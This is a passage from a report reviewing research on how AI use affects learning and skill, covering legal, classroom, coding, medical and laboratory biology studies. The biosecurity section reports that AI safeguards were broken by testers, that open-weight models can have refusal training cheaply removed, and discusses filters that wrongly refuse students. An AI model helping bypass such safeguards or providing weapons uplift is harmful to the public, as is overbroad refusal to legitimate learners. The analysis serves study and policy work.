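Two experiments with lawyers or law students also found gains. In a randomized trial at the University of Minnesota, students who used AI early in a legal assignment did better on a later part without it, as co-author Daniel Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. He is more worried about students using AI to revise work they have already done. A post by Midwest Frontier AI, whose writer commented on a draft of the study, notes that the trial was short and that the study warns of possible harm from longer use.

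Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, lasting three months, with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The lawyers in the AI group could use a specialised drafting tool in their daily work as well as in the test tasks. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, the tool raised the quality of their drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, as judged by attorneys who didn't know who had used AI.

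The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that those who had worked with the tool did 0.32 standard deviations (SD) better on average than those who hadn't. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience gained 0.45 SD. Junior lawyers had improved most while they had the AI, but without it they showed no average gain, and their results included more good performances and more poor ones. These figures come from press accounts of a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

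The lawyers got better at finding faults in someone else's draft, which makes this the most encouraging result for human oversight. It is also the most worrying result for the next generation, since today's juniors are supposed to become the experienced lawyers. But the difference between juniors and seniors is uncertain, because only 91 lawyers completed the study. The trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), specified a control group of only a third of participants, which would be about 30 lawyers, seniors and juniors combined. Google also funded the study and employed most of its authors, and the lawyers were trained to use the tool, which many users of a general assistant never are.

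Some experiments find neither a gain nor a loss once the AI is taken away. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference afterwards. Shen and Tamkin mention a study of consultants by Wiles and colleagues, who compare AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' extra technical ability disappeared when they no longer had the AI.

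### What separates the losses from the gains

| Experiment | Task | Unassisted test | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practise school maths | After practice | 17% lower with GPT Base, little loss with GPT Tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solve fractions, with pay unrelated to results | Immediately | 0.20 SD lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish two programming tasks as fast as possible | Immediately | 0.74 SD lower |
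| Contractor and Reyes | Learn a topic, with pay linked to results | Immediately and a week later | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD higher |
| Patent lawyers | Use a drafting tool at work | After three months | 0.32 SD higher |

The clearest difference is in what people were trying to do. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as quickly as possible and paid them a flat fee, so it was sensible for them to have the AI do the work. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the main task was to learn, which could explain why so few of them had the AI do everything. Both results may therefore be correct, one for employees facing a deadline and the other for students facing an exam. But a good reason to learn isn't always enough, since the Turkish students were at school to learn and still did worse.

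It also matters whether people get answers or explanations, and there is some randomized evidence on this. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, adults practising maths online saw either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation written by GPT-4. Those who saw explanations did better on new problems later, especially if they had tried each practice problem first. In 2022, Gajos and Mamykina gave people simulated AI advice about nutrition. People made better choices whether they saw a recommendation with an explanation or only the explanation, but they learned only in the second case, where they had to reach their own conclusion. People can therefore learn nothing from an explanation if it comes with an answer that saves them from having to think. This makes it less surprising that the developers who asked for repairs learned so little.

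Time spent working could also explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues fixed the number of problems, so anyone who copied answers could finish early and do less work. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same maximum time, and students with AI used the time they saved on writing to read more. An assistant that halves the time an exercise takes might do no harm if students spend the saved time on another exercise, but they may prefer to spend it on leisure.

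The evidence conflicts on whether prior expertise helps people keep what they gain from AI. Senior patent lawyers kept more of their gain than juniors, perhaps because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were good. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment by Cruces and colleagues, points the other way. After people had dealt with a workplace problem by email, the researchers took the AI away and asked them to explain the problem's cause as if to their boss. Contractor and Reyes report that adults with less education kept some of the benefit. But education isn't the same as expertise in the task, and remembering an explanation for a few minutes is easier than judging a patent application.

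A longer delay before the test doesn't consistently favour either side. The students in Contractor and Reyes's trial kept most of their gain for a week. But Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less on a later test. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that results did not differ significantly by type of task, length of study or version of the model. Small studies often miss real differences, but this finding is a reason not to treat any of these explanations as settled.

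### Making people ask less

If copying answers causes the loss, one remedy is to make the AI harder to copy from, as GPT Tutor did. Another is to limit when people can ask for help. In a 12-week chess training programme, all the students received AI tips at moments the system chose, and some could also request help at any time, a temptation they could not always resist. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, help on request can reduce practice and slow improvement, even when learners know it is bad for them.

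A milder approach is to leave the assistant available but penalize its use. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a memory task instead of a chatbot. For each item, people could rely on their own memory and earn the full reward if they remembered it, or use a reminder and earn less. They used reminders too often, even when this lost them money, partly because they underestimated their memories. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them which strategy was likely to earn more.

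This suggests that advice about one's own abilities, which psychologists call metacognitive feedback, could work better than a small charge. A chatbot might tell a student, "You solved the last three of these alone, so try this one first." But people in the memory experiment wanted to earn as much as possible that day, and good advice helped them do it. For a student who wants to finish homework before dinner, copying already works well, so advice would help only if the student cared more about the exam.

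Shen and Tamkin saw developers reread the instructions and rewrite their questions to the AI assistant, and they think this effort may have helped the developers learn. They expect learning to suffer more with AI agents and autocomplete tools, which can do the work without a carefully worded question. Their experiment used GPT-4o in a chat window, so it may understate how much learning developers lose with today's coding agents.

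Liu and colleagues doubt that hints or limits on use will help much, because people will always be tempted by an assistant that solves everything. They want developers to train AI to build people's long-term abilities instead of satisfying them immediately. Such an AI would be hard to sell if users could switch to a competitor that just gave them the answer. Schools can choose the software students use during lessons, but not what they use at home.

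### From fifteen minutes to years

The experiments by Liu and colleagues took about 15 minutes each and tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the loss lasts until the next day or grows with years of use. Multiplying a loss of 0.20 SD by the number of times a person uses AI would make no sense. If the loss comes from missing 11 practice problems, a person could make it up by doing 11 problems.

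A student who copies every exercise from an AI for ten years misses the practice in each new topic, and the topics build on one another. Someone who can't work with fractions will struggle with algebra even if they later stop using AI. But a student who fails an exam has a strong reason to change, and teachers can set more work in class. A short experiment leaves no time for these gaps to build up or for students and teachers to adapt, so it could overstate the long-term harm as easily as understate it.

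Almost everyone in these experiments learned to read and count before ChatGPT existed, so the results are weak evidence about children who grow up with it.

A trial lasting years would be difficult to run because the control group would have to avoid AI throughout. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem for a one-hour experiment by changing the recruitment platform and recording participants' screens, but a school could not record its pupils' screens at home for ten years. If 35% of a control group used AI just as the other group did, a true loss of 0.20 SD would be measured as 0.13 SD, and researchers would need more than twice as many participants to detect it.

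## Trials of whether AI teaches novices dangerous laboratory skills

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group AI and test whether that group does better than one without AI. The AI group can use it throughout the test, as an attacker would. The comparison group has internet access because a would-be attacker already has search engines, textbooks and YouTube. If AI only repeats what people could find from those sources in the same time, the uplift is zero, even if its answers look alarming. Researchers replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar skills.

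### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest such trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and versions of the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

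The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

There were too few successes to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

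In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter. The upper limit makes it unlikely that the AI of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists, but even a doubling would matter if enough people were trying.

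There were also signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that kind of progress into success.

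On the other hand, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. So the trial estimates what AI adds to the hands-on stage, but provides little evidence of how many novices could carry out an attack.

### What the forecasters expected

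In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results came out, to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks. The group consisted of superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and experts in biosecurity or virology.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
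| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so it is uncertain how much their accuracy differed, but Parry and colleagues' analysis suggests that the ranking is robust.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. That fivefold uplift would only roughly double the risk they first estimated, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory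 skill. Bostrom's definition of devastation involves 1.2 billion deaths, 12,000 times the 100,000 in the forecasting question.

### Larger gains on paper

Studies done entirely on computers find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts also answered four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three.

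The study was small. Ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming tasks. The study also shows little about learning, because nobody tested the novices after taking the AI away. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some novices would have done better by copying the model's answer.

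The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found a large effect on written work. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This ratio compares odds rather than success rates, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

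AISI adds that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. It gives no success rates and describes no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether this is more worrying than Hong and colleagues' result. A comparison group matters because a few novices in the Massachusetts trial succeeded without any AI.

The other published laboratory trial discussed here is a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked them to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone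 who got stuck.

### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the Massachusetts trial, had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The usual explanation for the gap between such scores and the trial's result is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A written answer can explain that unhealthy-looking cells are a sign of a problem, but a beginner still has to recognise them under a microscope. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

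Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation, because the AI also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any practical work, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having done so. But many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice what the original count suggested. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for the rest.

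This makes the trial less reassuring about newer AI. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Better advice might help novices much more, or they might still fail at a later practical step. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models that would show which is true. A senior researcher on the Massachusetts trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new leading models while it was running. He proposes a new trial about every six months.

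The result partly resembles those of the classroom trials, where access to a tutor often did little for learning. But most students in Tennessee rarely asked Khanmigo anything, whereas the novices in the laboratory sent an average of 23 messages a day. They struggled to know what to ask and to notice when an answer was wrong. They ordered materials sooner than people without AI, but no more accurately. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, although AISI reports that heavier users were more likely to succeed in its own studies. Neither finding shows whether heavier use affects success, because people chose how much to use the AI.

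Attackers might be more persistent than paid volunteers, and they might not need expert judgement. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and a whole procedure in weeks or months. They argue that only diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years to learn, and they think the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it. The trial supports their claim about basic techniques, since more than half the novices without AI learned to grow cells. It gives less support to their claim about whole procedures, since about 93% of the same group failed to complete the full sequence.

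They also point out that American universities award about 131,500 biology degrees a year. If basic skills were the main obstacle to an attack, many people would already have overcome it, yet almost none of them attack anyone. Either the remaining steps are difficult, in which case AI that helps experts is more dangerous than AI that helps beginners, or hardly anyone wants to take them, in which case the danger depends on whether AI reaches the few who do. Some violent groups already use AI. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosives. The finding doesn't show how much better their weapons became.

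Hands-on skill may also become less important as laboratories automate. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build, supply and repair the laboratory, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells or test whether novices could do anything dangerous. But a person who could send such requests to a well-stocked laboratory would need less practical skill than the volunteers in Massachusetts did.

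### Developers' own thresholds

Developers can't wait a year for a trial before each release, so they make their own judgements. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with making known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In July 2026, it treated its Claude Opus 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Both judgements are the company's assessment of its own product. Treating CB-1 as reached is also not a laboratory demonstration that novices can make a weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

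In June, the company said that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The outcome depends partly on how the company words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to cover assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the newer wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon to reach CB-2. The new test looks harder to meet, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. AI could greatly help a team of ordinary experts without being able to replace the best in the world, so a model below CB-2 may still be dangerous when experts use it.

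Outsiders can only partly check these judgements. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1, notes that the assessment depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The METR post recommends that researchers start developing trials with teams of experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

### Teaching biology without teaching weapons

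An AI system can teach most of biology, such as photosynthesis and inheritance, without revealing anything a developer would want to withhold. Advanced work on diseases is harder to teach safely. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create a vaccine. A filter that judges questions only by subject will therefore refuse some of the people trying to prevent outbreaks.

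Even an accurate filter would refuse many more students than attackers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people ask an AI about advanced biology and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else would stop nine attackers and refuse about 10,000 students. That could be worthwhile if one attack might kill thousands of people and most of the students lose only a few minutes.

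Filters are least worthwhile when they block information that is easy to find elsewhere, because an attacker, like a student, can get it from a textbook. They protect most when they withhold help that the internet can't supply, such as working out why a particular experiment failed. But students without a supervisor need this kind of help most. Strict limits on advanced biology might therefore do the most harm in places with few qualified teachers, where AI tutors have had some of their largest effects.

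OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now give some vetted users access to more advanced capabilities. This should make restrictions less of a burden for university researchers and drug companies. A teenager or a self-taught programmer would have more trouble proving that their interest was legitimate. Vetting also can't detect a trusted scientist who later decides to do harm.

People can also bypass the restrictions on AI models. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025, although this was becoming harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to break one model's protection against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one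 whose developer has published its internal parameters, and cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI estimated that such models were only four to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of a model's training, so there would be less to extract. AISI cites early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but says it's unclear how precisely it can separate dangerous abilities from harmless ones. It also values imperfect safeguards because they give governments and laboratories time to prepare defences.

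Controls on materials restrict learning much less. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious customer without stopping anyone from asking how viruses work, and the check applies whether the customer learned from an AI, a textbook or a university course. The United States has introduced new rules on such orders, according to a headline from *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. These checks can miss things, and the research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But an AI tutor has to refuse less when the other safeguards work better.

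## Records and surveys of study and work with AI

The trials described so far lasted between fifteen minutes and two school years, and researchers usually decided who got AI. Records from websites and clinics can cover a decade and millions of people, who use AI or ignore it as they like. But since nobody assigned the AI at random, researchers have to find a comparison that rules out other explanations for what they find.

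### Word problems and graph problems

More than four million students a year use ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. The company did not build a chatbot into it, so any effect of AI on how students use ALEKS comes from separate tools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a study by five researchers, four of them McGraw Hill employees, covers 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025.

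The study compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Suppose both kinds took ten minutes in 2022. If both later took eight, the students or the platform might have changed. If word problems took seven minutes but graph problems still took ten, the cause must be something that affects word problems in particular.

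The records look like the second case. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. If AI caused the fall, we would expect it to be larger among older students, because they do more of their work unsupervised.

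These percentages come from fitting a steady trend:

time on word problems relative to graph problems = e^(β × quarters since ChatGPT)

For college students, β is −0.0284, and e^(−0.0284 × 11) is about 0.73, which means a fall of about 27% by the end of the period, not on average over it. The fall is much more certain than its size, which depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the researchers assume a single drop instead of a steady decline, they get 10% for college students and 14% for high school students. If they allow the trend to curve, they get about 42% for both.

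Students who spend less time studying may still learn as much, since a good explanation from a chatbot might let them master a problem sooner. To test this, the researchers looked at 12.2 million response times from a test that colleges use to place students in maths courses. Students who had become quicker at word problems should have been quicker with or without supervision. Their time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when they were unsupervised, but didn't change when they were supervised.

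The evidence on learning comes from a much smaller sample, 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who once had a 60% chance of getting such a problem right would now have about a 53% chance. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same student's chance to about 74% and give the false impression that they had got better at maths.

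The 25% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 44%, and it is no longer statistically significant if the researchers assume a single drop. Scores fell under supervision and rose without it, which the researchers argue only AI could explain, but the two changes might have different causes. Students who use AI during an unsupervised test will score higher whether or not they have learned less, and something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, could have lowered supervised scores on word problems. The practice records and placement tests also cover different students, and nobody recorded who used AI. The study is therefore good evidence that many students now get through word problems with AI. It is weaker evidence that they know less as a result, although that would fit the lower exam scores in the Turkish experiment.

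Copied answers cause another problem, because ALEKS uses a student's answers to decide what to teach next. A student who copies gets credit for topics they haven't learned and moves on to harder ones. In the Taipei trial, an algorithm that chose each student's next problem improved learning, but such an algorithm needs answers that reflect what the student knows.

### Practice for contests that ban AI

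Competitive programmers practise for years and regularly have their skill measured. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for the changes that copying code from a chatbot should produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts needed overall and fewer quick corrections after a failure.

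Among 5,283 users with no link to elite contests, those with a stronger AI-style pattern improved less. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear relationship between the pattern and improvement in a comparison group of 1,407 users who had appeared in the finals of two international contests, which ban AI and admit people through qualifying rounds.

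Yao's explanation is that people who let AI replace practice don't learn enough to qualify for contests without AI, so those who do qualify are mostly people who used it to support their practice. He found some further evidence for this among contestants who took up the sport after GitHub's Copilot coding assistant appeared in 2021. Those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI-style pattern belonged to teams that did slightly better in the finals. A shift one standard deviation larger went with about 0.12 more solved problems, compared with an average of 4.8, and the difference was only borderline significant.

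The AI-style pattern may not measure AI use very well. At the same stage of their careers, users who joined shortly before Copilot showed the pattern as much as those who joined after it. The difference between older and newer users was also largest on fairly hard problems, which AI handled worst, though AI use should have made it largest on easy ones. The result for elite contestants is also fragile. More of them had stopped practising regularly, and when Yao included less active users, a stronger pattern went with smaller gains in this group as well.

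Another of Yao's results makes it harder to conclude that AI caused the slower improvement. If AI-style practice slows learning, users who move towards it should start to improve less than users who don't, but Yao found no such relationship in the open pool. The slower improvement appeared only when he compared different people, so it could reflect lasting differences between them, such as how much they enjoy finding their own mistakes. He says his evidence is about telling the two kinds of user apart and doesn't establish whether anyone can turn one kind into the other.

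His conclusion about testing is more convincing. When AI is freely available, a record of solved problems is weaker evidence of what a person can do alone, so an employer or university that needs to know will have to test people without AI.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most discussed evidence of deskilling outside experiments comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

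Before they had the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, with the AI switched off, the figure was 22.4%. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging more than 27 years in practice.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several objections critics have raised. One is that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for both makes the fall in the odds of detection slightly larger, at 31% instead of 27%, so age and sex don't explain it. The groups might still have differed in other ways, since the clinics had no recorded reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. The study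 also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

Another objection is that secondary measures didn't change significantly. But the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is similar to the drop in the main measure, and it only just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed. This is more reassuring, but they are so rare that the true number could have risen or fallen by nearly half.

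The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed over that winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, listed seasonal variation among the possible explanations and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that the fall was larger at clinics that started with higher detection rates. Chance alone would tend to produce this pattern, since a clinic that has had three unusually good months will probably do worse in the next three.

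Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a very short time for doctors to lose a skill they have had for decades, especially since they still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth and stopped looking as carefully. Budzyń and colleagues describe the result as an effect on doctors' behaviour. A lapse in attention would harm patients just as much as a lost skill, but it should be easier to correct.

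A Norwegian trial with a better design found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

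| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors in Poland (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Experienced doctors in Norway (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors in Norway (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using AI as before. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, so it doesn't refute the Polish study. The Norwegian 95% interval includes a 24% fall in the odds of detection, and the Polish interval includes a fall as small as 11%, so a loss of 15 or 20% would be consistent with both. A study by Okumura and colleagues also seems to have found no harm, judging by the title of an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

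The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep some of that gain. After allowing for differences between the doctors, the researchers found no clear lasting improvement, so the software seems to have improved the trainees' performance without teaching them to spot polyps better. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

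For most patients, how well the doctor and software do together matters more than how well the doctor does alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the Polish result is right, some trials may exaggerate this benefit, because doctors who alternate between working with and without AI might do worse without it than doctors who had never used it. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies for American veterans avoids this problem by comparing hospitals with and without the software. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection was still higher with AI, whatever the doctor's skill. A clinic that can rely on the software therefore has good reason to keep using it, and deskilling is a concern mainly if the software might fail or miss something.

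### Skills that survive an outage

The most encouraging workplace record comes from a call centre where an AI assistant helped staff answer customers' questions by chat. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied periods when the assistant broke down. According to Yao, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it.

Outages are useful to researchers because workers don't choose when they happen. But people also get faster with ordinary experience, so the estimated gain depends on how well the analysis accounts for that. A fast chat also doesn't necessarily solve the customer's problem. Still, the result makes sense if the assistant's replies gave workers good examples to learn from, as the AI-written cover letters did in the experiment by Lira and colleagues. Customers also often ask the same questions, so a worker has many chances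 to remember a good answer.

Other workplaces have had worse results. Yao mentions a 2023 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded the accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for. Sundaresan and Güler (2025) found that hospital emergency departments learned more slowly from experience after adopting software that recommended decisions. AI route suggestions made less skilled taxi drivers more productive but not more skilled.

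One difference may be that a call-centre worker reads each suggested reply before sending it, whereas an accountant may see only the finished result. The accountants' loss also casts more doubt on whether people can supervise machines, because a firm that holds its staff responsible for the software's work assumes they could tell if it was wrong.

### What people say about their own use

Conversation logs give a rough idea of how students use AI when no researcher is giving them instructions. Fan cites an Anthropic report that classified about 47% of 574,740 student conversations with its chatbot, Claude, as "direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion. Students mostly handed over demanding work, such as creating something (39.8%) or analysing something (30.2%). Some students may have been checking work they had already done, which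 the logs wouldn't show.

Teachers also delegate work to AI. In a similar report on educators, teachers had the AI do the grading in nearly half of the conversations about assessment. If AI both writes and marks an essay, the teacher may never find out that the student didn't understand the subject.

Surveys that ask students directly are less alarming. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes two surveys of school students, the later one published by Chen and colleagues in 2026, in which about as many admitted to cheating as before ChatGPT. These surveys and the more alarming evidence could both be accurate. A student who used to copy from a friend may now copy from a chatbot, which leaves the amount of cheating unchanged, and many students don't consider using AI on homework to be cheating. Surveys of college students that make embarrassing admissions easier find that between 20% and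 34% have used AI to cheat, but they don't measure how often.

Some students also give false answers. Researchers compared what 70 undergraduates said with how they had worked and what they had written. A fifth of those in a philosophy course relied heavily on AI for every written assignment. Of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use, more than half denied it. The study is small, and detecting AI-written text is unreliable, so some of the denials may have been honest. Even so, a survey that finds little change in student behaviour is weak evidence against the large change in the ALEKS records.

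Workers have less reason to hide their use of AI, but surveys still rely on them to judge their own thinking. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people about 936 occasions on which they used generative AI at work. Margondai and colleagues report that people who had more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking. Trust might make people careless, or people might trust AI most with easy tasks, such as tidying up an email, that don't need much critical thinking.

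Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially if they were young, and that cognitive offloading accounted statistically for much of the relationship. This could happen even if AI did no harm. Suppose 100 strong thinkers average 80 on a test and 100 weaker ones average 60, and that 30 of the strong thinkers and 70 of the weaker ones use AI heavily. The heavy users will average 66 and everyone else 74. Adding offloading to the analysis wouldn't rule this out, because the weaker thinkers would probably offload more too.

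A survey of 1,943 American workers by Kim and colleagues (2026) raises the same difficulty. People who said AI complemented their own effort worked harder after it arrived, while people who said it replaced their effort did not. Perhaps employers could get their staff to work harder by introducing AI as an aid, or perhaps hard-working people are more likely to see AI that way.

Surveys measure how far AI has spread more reliably. According to a Pew Research Center survey cited by Margondai and colleagues, 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that at least some of their work was done with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Most were still working without it, so if AI does cause deskilling, employers would have seen only a small part of it so far, and many still had staff who could have helped others relearn a skill.

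### Calculators, satnavs and autopilots

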